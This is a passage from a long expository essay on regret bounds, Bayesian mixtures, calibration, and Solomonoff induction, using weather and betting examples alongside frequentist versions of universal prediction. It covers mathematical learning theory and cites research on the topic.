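| 10 | 45.8 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 146 | 245.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The uniform prior does better in ordinary years, when between about 12% and 88% of days are wet. The minimax forecaster in the last column gives each possible year a probability proportional to the highest probability that any constant forecaster gives it, so its regret is the same in every year. Because the probabilities of all possible years sum to 1, any other forecaster must give some year a lower probability and so have a higher regret in that year. But the minimax forecaster requires the number of days in advance, and its forecasts are much harder to compute. The Krichevsky–Trofimov forecaster needs only two running counts,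 and its maximum regret is just 0.3 higher.

If wet and dry days strictly alternate, even the best constant forecast, about 50%, has a total loss of 253. The learner can do better with a pool of experts whose forecasts depend on whether the previous day was wet. It keeps separate Krichevsky–Trofimov counts for days after rain and days after dry weather, and its regret is at most 6.6. The best expert in this pool has zero loss on the alternating weather, so the learner's loss is also at most 6.6. Koolen describes an efficient way to average over many such pools, which look back different numbers of days. This method works very well for data compression, where log loss corresponds to the length of the compressed file.

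### From regret to confidence sets

So far the guarantees involve no true chance of rain. If one assumes that such a chance exists and is the same every day, independently of other days, a regret bound also helps to estimate it. Clerico, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis*, develop this method for a large family of statistical models. For rain it works as follows:

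1. Divide the probability that the learner gave to the weather so far by the probability under the true chance of rain. This ratio starts at 1. Its expected value after the next day always equals its current value, because the learner's probabilities for "wet" and "dry" add up to 1.
2. A nonnegative quantity with this property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. So with probability at least 95%, the loss of the true chance never exceeds the learner's by more than ln 20, or 3.0.
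3. After a year, the Krichevsky–Trofimov learner's loss is at most 3.6 above that of the best constant. The loss of the true chance is therefore at most 6.6 above that of the best constant.

After 146 rainy days in 365, the values of q that satisfy this condition run from 31% to 49.5%. The usual 95% confidence interval is narrower, from about 35% to 45%, but it holds only for a number of days fixed in advance. Someone who recalculates it daily and stops as soon as it excludes some suspected value will exclude the true value far more than 5% of the time. The interval from regret is wider because it remains valid under daily checking, provided each day's interval uses that day's regret bound. Its frequentist guarantee therefore doesn't depend on when the researcher planned to stop. Yudkowsky found that dependence in frequentist methods absurd.

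We can get this interval just by knowing that an algorithm with low regret exists, without running it. The algorithm here is a Bayesian mixture, but the interval's 95% guarantee holds whether or not anyone believes the prior.

### Other ways of scoring a forecast

The match between Bayes and worst-case methods is closest for log loss. In *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998) showed how the smallest regret a forecaster can guarantee against N experts depends on the loss. It is about ln N for log loss and about half that for squared error, however many days the forecasting lasts. For absolute loss, the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry), it grows like √(T ln N) over T days. The same result applies to right-or-wrong predictions, because absolute loss is also the chance of being wrong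 if you predict "rain" with probability equal to the forecast.

With ten forecasters, the bound for squared error is 1.2 both after one year and after ten years. The bound for absolute loss rises from 20.5 to 64.8 between those times.

The difference comes from the curvature of the loss. Suppose one forecaster says 100% and another says 0%. A learner who says 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not it rains, while the two forecasters average 0.5. The learner gains on that average whenever the forecasters disagree, and over time these gains outweigh the lead a forecaster could build by luck. With absolute loss, the learner loses 0.5, which is exactly the forecasters' average, and gains nothing.

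Forecasts with low regret in log loss can also lead to terrible yes-or-no decisions. Suppose dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one. The uniform-prior forecaster gives probabilities of rain of 50%, 33%, 50%, 40% and so on, always 50% before a dry day and less before a wet one. Its regret in log loss after 365 days is only 2.7, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% makes the wrong choice every day. Always leaving the umbrella at home would have been wrong only on the 182 wet days.

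This can't happen on average if the weather comes from one of the hypotheses in the mixture. *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) shows that a small expected regret in log loss then guarantees that, for every bounded loss, the forecaster's expected loss is only slightly higher than that of someone who knows the true probabilities. For a countable list of hypotheses, the excess per day shrinks like 1/√T.

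An average over many possible histories is of limited use to someone who will see only one of them. Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, therefore give a bound on the excess that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. After T days, the bound is of order 1/√(Tδ), and they prove that the dependence on δ can't be substantially improved without further assumptions. Reducing the chance of failure from 10% to 0.1% makes the bound ten times as large, and returning it to its original size takes 100 times as many days.

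### A forecaster who was certain and wrong

Suppose one of ten forecasters says either 0% or 100% every day and is right on 364 days of the year. On the day of the mistake, this forecaster gives probability zero to what happens, so Bayes' rule permanently reduces their weight to zero. Sterkenburg points out that this doesn't harm the mixture as long as some predictor remains. But if the other nine always say 50%, the learner loses its only useful source of information.

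Exponential weights, tuned for right-or-wrong predictions by ten forecasters over one year, has a learning rate of η = 0.22. Each mistake multiplies a forecaster's weight by e^(−0.22), which reduces it by only 20%.

A Bayesian can fix this by adding an expert who says 99% whenever this forecaster says 100%, and 1% whenever they say 0%. This expert would lose 8.3 over the year, against 253 for saying 50% every day. The Bayesian has to think of adding the expert beforehand, whereas exponential weights can tolerate a wrong forecast made with certainty without this addition, because the loss is bounded. The Bayesian's severe penalty is appropriate, though, for a gambler who stakes everything on each forecast, since one such mistake would ruin them.

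A Bayesian would also use the forgiving weights if they believed that exactly one expert's calls were correct apart from random errors, at a rate of 1/(1 + e^η). With η = 0.22, this error rate is 44%. For a ten-year contest, the best η is 0.07 and the error rate is 48%. As with the minimax estimate of a coin's bias, it would be odd to hold a belief that depends on the number of rounds.

### The hardest prior

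A two-day contest against the constant forecasters shows a general reason why worst-case methods so often have a Bayesian description. If both days have the same weather, the best constant forecast in hindsight has a loss of zero. If one is wet and one dry, the best constant is 50%, with a loss of 1.39. The minimax forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on the first day, and on the second gives an 80% chance that the first day's weather will repeat. Each matching pair of days therefore has a probability of 0.4, and each mixed pair 0.1. The regret is then 0.92 for a matching pair and 2.30 − 1.39 = 0.92 for a mixed one.

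Now suppose the weather on the two days is random with exactly these probabilities, and every forecaster knows them. The same forecasts are then the correct conditional probabilities, so no forecaster can expect a lower loss. Their expected regret is again 0.92, so no forecaster can guarantee a regret below 0.92. A Bayesian would also make these forecasts, starting from a prior that gives equal probability to an 11% and an 89% daily chance of rain.

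Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, prove a general version for bounded, continuous losses that are convex in the forecast. The proof works backwards from the last day:

1. Let the adversary choose a probability distribution over the last day's weather instead of the weather itself. This doesn't help the adversary, since an average is never higher than its largest term.
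2. The expected regret is now convex in the forecast and linear in the adversary's probabilities. Under these conditions, John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that it makes no difference who moves first, so the adversary can announce the distribution before the learner forecasts.
3. A learner who knows the distribution should minimize expected loss, as a Bayesian does.
4. The same argument applies to the day before, and so on back to the first day.

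The best guaranteed regret therefore equals the expected regret of a Bayesian who knows the distribution of the weather, when that distribution is chosen to make this regret as large as possible. The distribution is over whole sequences of weather, and it need not be a mixture of the experts in the pool. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out that for some finite pools, the minimax regret under log loss is well below the regret that any mixture of the experts can guarantee.

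The link with mixtures is tighter when forecasters are compared with someone who knows the true source of the data. Merhav and Feder report that for every forecaster there is a mixture of the possible sources whose expected log loss is at least as low under every source. This resembles Wald's theorem and means that forecasters need only consider mixtures. The mixture under the hardest prior has the best worst case. Merhav and Feder also argue that this worst-case standard is less pessimistic than it sounds, because under that prior almost all sources are nearly as hard as the worst one.

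A Bayesian can take these results as support for Yudkowsky's view that Bayes explains why good algorithms work, including those that frequentists invent. A frequentist can answer that the prior is an output of the calculation, since one must first specify the loss, the pool and the length of the contest, and then solve for the prior that makes the problem hardest. In a three-day contest, for example, the minimax forecast for a repeat on the second day is 79.5% instead of 80%. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi avoid calling the starting weights "prior probabilities" because their setting isn't Bayesian. Frey and colleagues write that the weights need not accurately represent prior knowledge, as long as they don't exclude the true source.

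The Bayesian reading is fairly natural for log loss. The Krichevsky–Trofimov prior doesn't depend on the length of the contest, comes close to the minimax regret, and is a belief that a reasonable person could hold about an unfamiliar climate. The reading is much harder to defend for right-or-wrong calls, where the matching belief about the experts' error rate changes with the length of the contest.

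### Is the forecaster calibrated?

Regret measures how a forecaster does relative to others. Forecasts can also be compared with the weather itself, and they are called calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The statistician Philip Dawid brought this idea from weather forecasting into mathematical statistics in 1982, when he proved that a Bayesian's own prior gives probability 1 to the Bayesian being calibrated in the long run.

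The reason is a version of the law of large numbers. If we score each day as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, then subtract the forecast, the expected difference is zero every day under the forecaster's own probabilities, whatever has happened before. On 100 days with a forecast of 70%, the forecaster expects 70 wet days, give or take about 5. Over infinitely many such days, the average difference goes to zero with probability 1. A Bayesian who is miscalibrated in the long run has therefore seen an event to which they gave probability 0.

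As with the other results that use the forecaster's own probabilities, this certainty is not evidence that the forecasts are good. David Oakes showed in 1985 that no deterministic forecaster, Bayesian or not, is calibrated on every sequence. If it rains on every day with a forecast below 50% and on no other day, the forecasts are not calibrated. Every deterministic forecasting rule has such a sequence of weather, because the rule fixes each forecast from the past.

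Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but it could still follow Oakes's sequence. For the uniform-prior forecaster, that sequence is the same alternation of dry and wet days that defeated the person with the umbrella.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated on every sequence. This holds even against an adversary who knows the forecaster's method and past forecasts, as long as the adversary chooses each day's weather before the forecaster draws a random number. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi mention several proofs, including one by Sergiu Hart that uses the minimax theorem. If the adversary had to announce the probability of rain each day, the forecaster could forecast that probability, rounded to the nearest percent, and the law of large numbers would make the forecasts almost calibrated. The minimax theorem implies that some randomized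 method does equally well without the announcement.

A small amount of randomness can be enough. Several researchers later replaced the sharp boundary at 50% with a gradual one, so that forecasts of 49.9% and 50% count as nearly the same. A deterministic forecaster can pass this weaker test on every sequence. On the alternating weather, for instance, its forecasts soon stay close to 50%, and it rains on half the days.

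Foster and Vohra's method is well calibrated without using any knowledge of the weather, so good calibration is weak evidence that a forecaster has such knowledge. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give the example of a forecaster who says 50% every day while wet and dry days alternate. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but misses an obvious pattern. They describe a stricter standard that also checks calibration on selected days, such as every second day or the days after three dry ones. A randomized forecaster can pass any countable list of such checks, but someone still has to choose the list, much as a learner has to choose the pool of experts. These limits of calibration are a problem for *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, which makes calibration one of its two main requirements.

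Calibration can conflict with low regret. If it rains at random on 70% of days, a calibrated forecaster has to say about 70%, and has an average absolute loss of 0.42. A forecaster who always says 100% has an average loss of only 0.30. Exaggerating lowers the expected absolute loss, but stating the true probability minimizes expected log loss and squared error.

### Certain of success

The philosopher Gordon Belot thinks the Bayesian's certainty is itself a defect. In *Objectivity and Bias*, he considers someone who sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones and has to keep guessing whether the two are equally common in the long run. For the weather, the question is whether half of all days will be wet. A method is open-minded if, whatever the record so far, some continuation would change its answer. For any such method, one can build a sequence on which its answer never settles, by extending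 the record until the answer is yes, then until it is no, and so on forever.

Belot shows that such sequences are typical in the sense that a typical continuous curve is too jagged to have a slope anywhere. But a Bayesian must give the whole set of them probability zero. A sensible person facing this task would admit that their method might fail, and Belot objects that Bayesian standards of rationality don't allow this.

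One reply is that "typical" in this sense has little to do with what we should expect. By the same standard, the share of heads in an endless series of tosses typically never settles down, yet few people doubt that it would for a fair coin. Belot acknowledges that the notion's relevance is open to question. He also discusses two ways of relaxing the Bayesian framework to allow modesty. Brian Weatherson replaces the single prior with a set of priors, and Adam Elga drops the requirement that probabilities add up correctly over infinitely many cases. Belot finds both encouraging but incomplete, because a theory of rationality has to supply one starting point for every question, whereas a statistician can choose a prior to suit the problem.

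The regret bound is a more modest reason to use the same forecasts. Suppose a Bayesian gives equal weight to a 50% and a 70% daily chance of rain. They are certain that their opinion will eventually settle on one of the two. On some sequences it will swing between them forever, but even then their total log loss never exceeds that of the better forecast by more than ln 2, or about 0.69.

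## Predicting any computable sequence: Solomonoff induction

Someone had to choose the pool of experts for every mixture so far. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture that seems to make this choice unnecessary, because its pool contains every pattern that a computer program can produce. For the horse races, a pool of every possible sequence was useless because all the sequences had equal weight. Solomonoff instead gave short programs much more weight than long ones.

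### Programs as hypotheses

Suppose the data are an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and we want a probability for each bit before we see it. In its modern form, Solomonoff induction works as follows:

1. Choose a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer if it gets the right program. It reads its program one bit at a time and can't erase its output.
2. Give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of typing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit.
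3. Write M(x) for the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, counting only the part of each program that the machine reads before it has printed x.
4. After seeing x, predict a 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

The last step is Bayesian updating, which removes the programs that contradict the data and keeps the relative weights of the rest. Suppose we have seen ten zeros. On some machine, "print zeros forever" might take 12 bits and "print ten zeros, then ones forever" 20 bits. If these were the only programs left, the probability that the next digit is 1 would be 2^(−20)/(2^(−12) + 2^(−20)), or about 0.4%.

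A program can also use further input bits as coin tosses, so the hypotheses include random sources such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The predictor is essentially a Bayesian mixture of all these sources, in which each source μ has a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ.

### The error bound

If the data come from any computable source μ, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Solomonoff also proved a bound on the total error, which *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives with its constant:

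expected total squared error ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2)/2

The proof has two steps:

1. By the regret bound for mixtures, the predictor's expected total log loss is at most K(μ) × ln 2 above that of someone who knows μ.
2. In each round, the expected extra log loss is at least twice the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability. The squared differences therefore add up to at most half the bound from the first step.

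For a source with a 500-bit program, the extra log loss over an infinite sequence is at most 347, and the total squared error is at most 173. The predicted probability can therefore be wrong by 0.1 or more in at most about 17,300 rounds on average. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) confirms the constant. Some authors sum the squared errors for both symbols, which doubles the squared-error bound to 347.

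If the sequence involves no chance, we can also count wrong guesses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit of about 1.4 errors per bit of program, or 693 for a 500-bit program. Always guessing the more probable symbol leads to at most 500 errors. Each wrong guess means that the predictor gave the correct symbol a probability of at most one half, which at least halves the probability it has given to the whole sequence, and that probability can never fall below 2^(−500).

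The bound doesn't limit when the errors happen. A short program can print 0s for 2^400 steps and then switch to 1s, and the predictor will give the first 1 a low probability, however long it has been right. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter notes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that the probability of a wrong prediction goes to zero more slowly than any computable function with a finite sum. No one can therefore calculate in advance how long to wait before trusting the predictions.

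### A universal prior, for each machine

Bayesians usually have to justify a prior for each problem, but Solomonoff's prior covers every computable source at once. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and gives more weight to the simpler ones. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to the standard axioms of set theory, in which one can formulate all of mathematics. They write that the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is now arguably solved.

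But program length depends on the machine. Suppose the prior of a universal machine U gives ten zeros in a row a probability of 1%. Another machine, V, prints ten zeros and then ones forever if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the program on U. V can run every program that U can, so it is also universal. After ten zeros, the probability that the next bit is 1 under V's prior is at least 0.5/(0.5 + 0.005), or 99%.

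If the eleventh bit is a 0, V's predictions match U's from then on, and V's total log loss is never more than one bit (0.69) above U's. In general, switching machines changes the bounds by a constant that depends only on the two machines, but this constant can be huge. If V needed a 1,000-bit prefix to run a program for U, its loss could be 1,000 bits higher. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) cites a proof that a bad enough machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large. Hutter calls formally identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest.

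Averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid having to choose one. Young proves that any such average is itself a Solomonoff prior for some universal machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

Defenders often reply that the choice of Solomonoff prior stops mattering in the long run. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) explains why. Given any two Solomonoff priors, each gives every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. By a standard theorem about Bayesian updating, each then gives probability 1 to their predictions converging. But Sterkenburg adds that for any two of these priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Convergence in the long run also doesn't help with early predictions, such as that of the eleventh bit.

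Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) offer a newer answer in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They give up an absolute notion of simplicity and let the machine look up everything the user already has, such as programming languages, software and data. A short program is then one that is easy to reach from this "information vantage point." For example, someone with a copy of *Hamlet* needs only a few words to specify the whole text.

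Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, on any data, the predictor's regret relative to a rival is at most a constant plus the information about the data that the rival's program contains and the user lacks. A program that includes next year's racing results can win easily, but nobody can write it today, which is a good reason not to worry about such rivals. However, the result only limits regret, like the bettor's guarantee, and they acknowledge that the predictions may still be inaccurate. People with different information also get different priors, which seems closer to subjective Bayesianism than to the single universal prior that made the theory attractive.

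### Putnam's sequence

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's search for a formal logic of induction. His proof uses the same kind of sequence as Oakes's argument about calibration, in which the next term is 1 whenever the predictor gives 1 a probability below 50%, and 0 otherwise.

For example, take a learner that keeps separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. After r ones in d such cases, it predicts a 1 with probability (r + 1)/(d + 2). A learner of this type handled the alternating weather well. Putnam's construction gives:

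| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Bit produced | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

From the fourth bit on, the sequence repeats 0011 forever. The learner never assigns the correct bit a probability above 50%, so it does no better than a coin toss on this simple pattern. A learner that uses the previous two bits would soon predict this sequence, but the same construction gives another sequence that this second learner fails to predict.

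For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a slightly longer program can run it and output the opposite of each prediction. Every computable predictor is therefore wrong at every step on some computable sequence. Solomonoff's predictor converges on every computable sequence, so no program can compute it.

The construction also works against Solomonoff's predictor, but the resulting sequence isn't computable. In *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, an online discussion he began in 2022, Ebtekar works out that the predicted probabilities for this sequence approach 50%. A program that contains the first n bits and prints them is about n bits long, so the predictor's total loss is at most a constant above the loss from always predicting 50%.

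### Levin's repair and its limits

To mix all the computable sources, we would need a list of them. No program can produce this list, because some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another, and no general test can identify these programs. In 1971 Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous by including them in the mixture.

This makes M(x) semi-computable, meaning a computer can approximate it from below. The computer runs all the programs in parallel for longer and longer, adding each program's weight when it prints x. The estimate never falls and approaches M(x). The class of everything that can be approximated this way contains its own universal mixture, so Putnam's argument doesn't apply to M itself.

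M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), because some programs print x and then nothing more, so mathematicians call M a semi-measure. Someone who used these numbers as betting odds could face a sure loss. Neth describes two remedies: rescaling the numbers, or treating the missing part as the probability that the sequence ends.

A more serious problem is that a prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both parts keep growing. Suppose the search has found programs with a total weight of 0.04 that print x, and 0.03 of that weight belongs to programs that print a 1 next. The estimated probability of a 1 is 75%. If the search then finds programs with a further weight of 0.06 that all print x followed by a 0, the estimate falls to 30%. The estimate eventually converges, but no one can tell at any stage how close it is to its limit.

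No cleverer algorithm can approximate the predictions from below either. Sterkenburg gives a short proof:

1. Suppose some program could produce rising estimates of the predicted probability of a 1. Once an estimate passes 50%, the true prediction must be above 50% too.
2. Write down ones until an estimate for the next bit passes 50%. This must happen, because the predictor learns the sequence of all ones.
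3. Write a 0 there, then go back to writing ones until it happens again, and so on forever.
4. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives a 1 more than 50% before infinitely many zeros. This contradicts its convergence on every computable sequence.

Sterkenburg therefore questions what Levin's version gains as a method of prediction. Anyone willing to accept predictions that no program can compute could mix the computable sources directly and get ordinary probabilities.

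### Whether approximating the ideal means anything

In practice one can limit the length and running time of the programs and raise the limits as computers improve. Solomonoff thought his method could still serve as a "gold standard" for induction. Steinhardt rejected this in 2014 and complained that people talk about computable approximations to Solomonoff induction "as if such notions were meaningful." He didn't explain the remark, but Sterkenburg's argument supports it.

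For any forecasting program, such as one that always outputs 50%, we can design a universal machine that runs it on a very short input and needs more bits or time to run anything else than the search allows. The limited search then finds only this program, so always predicting 50% counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. If every computable method approximates the ideal for some machine, the claim that machine learning is approaching it is uninformative.

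Sterkenburg also thinks that the ideal gives little guidance. Its distinctive advantage is that it converges for every computable source, which no computable approximation can do. We can't tell from the theory which approximation will do better over the next thousand predictions. We are left with the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks whether we needed so much mathematics for that. Someone who specifies a machine and the limits does make a definite proposal that others can test. But if it works, the theory can't explain all of its success, because a machine like V is equally good according to the theory.

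Neth presents a dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff induction. They answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that all Solomonoff priors converge, and the objection that no one can compute these priors by saying that we can use approximations. But computable approximations needn't converge with each other, because each one gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another may not. As a simple case, take two computable priors, one that treats every bit as a fair coin toss and one that is certain that every bit is zero. They never come to agree, because even after a million zeros the first still gives the next bit only a one-half probability of being zero.

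A defender could say that a reasoner's real probabilities are Solomonoff's, and that the approximations are only tools for reporting them. But Neth doubts that a physical reasoner, human or artificial, can hold a prior that no program could compute.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much a near-ideal predictor can lose. A predictor is near-ideal if its expected total log loss, on sequences drawn from the universal mixture, is only slightly higher than the ideal predictor's. Suppose an opening string has a probability of one in a million under the mixture, after which the predictor always gives each of the next 10,000 bits a 50% chance of being 1. This adds at most 0.01 bits to its expected loss, because the string is so rare. But if the true source always begins with that string, the predictor's next 10,000 predictions are no better than chance.

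A gap of 0.01 bits adds at most 0.007 to the total squared error, averaged over sources according to the prior. For a single source, the extra error can be of order η × 2^K(μ), and Li and Teng prove that infinitely many sources come this close to the worst case. The choice of machine also matters more for an approximate predictor. If program lengths on two machines differ by up to c bits, an exact predictor loses only about c bits by using the wrong machine, but the bound for an approximate predictor multiplies the gap by 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10.

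No computable predictor can keep η finite over an endless sequence. If one could, Li and Teng's bound would imply that it converges on every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument rules out. A computable predictor can keep η small only over a fixed length. Li and Teng's result still gives "approximation" a precise meaning once the machine is fixed, and it suggests that a near-ideal predictor is reliable on sources that are common under that machine's prior but not on rare ones.

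Ebtekar and colleagues still defend the ideal as a baseline for understanding how real systems deviate from it. They expect only a learner with unlimited resources to be purely Bayesian, because only such a learner can commit to a universal prior at the start. A learner with limited resources keeps discovering new programs to consider, so they expect practical methods to be partly Bayesian and partly frequentist.

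### Neural networks

One way to approximate the mixture is to train a neural network on the output of random programs. Each training sequence comes from a program drawn from the prior, and the network learns to predict the next symbol with low log loss. The Bayesian mixture has the lowest possible average loss, so a network that came close to that loss would have to make nearly the same predictions. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks this way, with limits on the programs' length and running time.

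Ebtekar and colleagues report that the networks did well on new inputs, and they point out that the training data can't fully explain this. The no-free-lunch argument implies that the networks' design must also favor some continuations over others.

Other researchers build the preference for short descriptions into the method. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a network meant to approximate the best possible compression algorithm, which is equivalent to Solomonoff's predictor. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that earlier theories of this kind didn't lead directly to practical training objectives for large networks. It links the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to programs for a universal machine, and proves compression guarantees that hold in the limit.

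Other work looks for a simplicity bias that networks already have. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues of networks that learn functions from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random many times and recorded how often each function appeared. The frequencies roughly followed 2^(−C), where C is the function's complexity as measured by the Lempel–Ziv compression method. They see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, since in both cases every hypothesis is possible but simple ones get exponentially more weight.

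Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but objects to treating this prior as a stand-in for a universal one. Any computable predictor favors sequences that are short in some code, so the useful thing to learn is which code matches these networks and which kinds of data suit that code. I agree, because the measured bias would help explain the networks' success even if no one had defined a universal prior.

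Feder and colleagues explain the success of large networks without a universal machine. They call a function simple if a large share of the network's possible parameter settings produce it or a similar function. A larger share means less regret, as with experts whose weights add up. In a deep network, many different settings produce the same function, so these shares vary enormously. In a linear model, the shares are all about equally small, so every function is about equally hard to learn.

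## Competing with every program: frequentist versions of Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction attracts people to Bayesian methods because it considers every computable pattern, whereas frequentist methods seem to need a limit on model complexity. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt replies that the horse bettor's method also works when the experts are all Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer running one program, so the method covers every program, as Solomonoff induction does. The learner tries to do nearly as well as the best program under any bounded loss, whatever the data are.

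### Starting weights for an infinite pool

Infinitely many experts can't share the same starting weight, because the total would be infinite. Steinhardt numbers the machines from the shortest description to the longest and charges more for those further down the list. Write h_i for the share of trust that a rival puts on machine i. The rival may follow one machine throughout or divide its trust among many. Steinhardt's penalty for the rival's complexity, known as a regularizer, is

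ψ(h) = the sum over all i of h_i ln(i² h_i)

Steinhardt states that a single learner can keep its average regret after T rounds to at most √(ψ(h)/T) against every such rival h. For a rival that always follows machine i, the penalty ψ(h) is 2 ln i. About 2^k machines have descriptions of at most k bits, so the penalty for any of them, or any blend of them, is at most 2k ln 2, or 1.39k. He concludes that the learner gets within ε of the best k-bit machine after roughly k/ε² rounds.

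The penalty is almost the same as relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. If the learner starts with weight w_i on machine i, the relative entropy of h from those weights is the sum of h_i ln(h_i/w_i). The numbers 1/i² add up to 1.645, so we can take w_i = 0.608/i² as weights that add up to 1. Substituting them gives

relative entropy = ψ(h) + ln 1.645 ≈ ψ(h) + 0.5

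Choosing this regularizer therefore amounts to starting with 61% of the weight on the first machine, 15% on the second, 7% on the third and so on. In 2005, Hutter and Poland had already suggested nearly the same weights for infinite pools.

The regret proof for exponential weights needs only one change. The final total weight is the sum of w_i e^(−η × loss of machine i). Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, the logarithm of this total is at least −η × (the rival's loss) minus the relative entropy. The other steps stay the same, so

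regret ≤ (relative entropy)/η + ηT/8

The constant 0.5 matters for the first machine, where ψ is 0. As written, Steinhardt's formula guarantees that the learner never does worse than this machine. Such a learner would have to copy the first machine forever, because if it relied on any other while level with the first, it could fall behind in the next round. Adding a small constant to ψ removes this restriction and hardly affects the figures for longer programs.

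### A prior that nobody has to believe

These weights serve much of the purpose of Solomonoff's prior. Their total is fixed, so giving one program more weight leaves less for the others, and the order of the list depends on the programming language. In the comments on his essay, Steinhardt raises a version of Goodman's difficulty, in which every machine has a slightly longer twin that behaves differently only from now on. He complains that a Bayesian only gives the twin a low prior probability, but his own regularizer likewise gives it a low starting weight.

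The weights have the form of a prior, but the online learner doesn't need to justify them as beliefs. As with the bettor's starting weights, nobody has to believe that the first machine has a 61% chance of being right. A Bayesian who doesn't believe the prior loses the main argument for updating, but the online learner can treat the weights as dividing up a limited amount of protection against different rivals.

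In a related argument, Sterkenburg points out that Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes that a computable process generates the data, and it is hard to know whether nature works that way. A regret guarantee only requires the rival methods to be computable, which is more plausible because people have to build them. He compares this guarantee to Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction, that it will succeed if any method can. But he adds that low regret doesn't ensure that the learner's predictions converge whenever some rival's do.

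Some recent results still make the stronger assumption that the data come from a computable probability distribution. Frey and colleagues do so when they consider all programs, whereas Steinhardt's guarantee covers data that no program could generate.

Bayesian updating also has this advantage for log loss. Steinhardt notes that his strategy is ordinary Bayesian updating in that case, and Solomonoff's mixture has a total log loss at most 500 bits above that of any 500-bit program, on every sequence. The frequentist version adds a similar kind of guarantee for other losses.

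Steinhardt suspects that the choice of loss could matter if the world is unpredictable in ways the loss ignores, though he says he hasn't worked out the mathematics. Suppose someone bets on the winners of two-horse races, and the data also include finishing times. In each race, program A gives one horse a 70% chance, and that horse wins seven times out of ten, but A models the times badly. Program B always gives each horse 50% but assigns the recorded times in each race twice the probability that A does. After 100 races, a Bayesian who updates on all the data will have shifted the odds toward B by a factor of about 2^88. Exponential weights, scored on winners alone, will favor A. A Bayesian can reply that the pool also contains a program that predicts winners like A and times like B, which will eventually overtake both, but the combined program is longer and starts with less weight.

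### One learning rate for every program

The bound on regret depends on η, and the best η depends on which program turns out to be best. A program's complexity, k, is minus the natural logarithm of its starting weight. Solomonoff's weights give a 500-bit program a weight of 2^(−500), so its complexity is about 347. The best η for it over T rounds is √(8 × 347/T), which makes the bound on average regret √(347/(2T)). This bound falls to 0.1 after about 17,300 rounds. For a 10-bit program, which has a complexity of about 6.9, the best η over the same number of rounds is about a seventh as large.

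| Bound on average regret after 17,300 rounds | Against a 10-bit program | Against a 500-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.057, best for 10 bits | 0.014 | 0.36 |
| η = 0.40, best for 500 bits | 0.051 | 0.10 |

No one knows beforehand which program will win, so Steinhardt's formula requires more than exponential weights with a fixed rate. Hutter and Poland worked on this problem with an infinite version of Hannan's method, which adds random noise to the experts' records. Simply following the program with the best record would fail, because an infinite pool always contains programs that happen to fit everything so far. In each round, their learner does the following:

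1. For each program, take η times its past loss and add its complexity k.
2. Subtract a random bonus, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
3. Follow the program with the lowest score.

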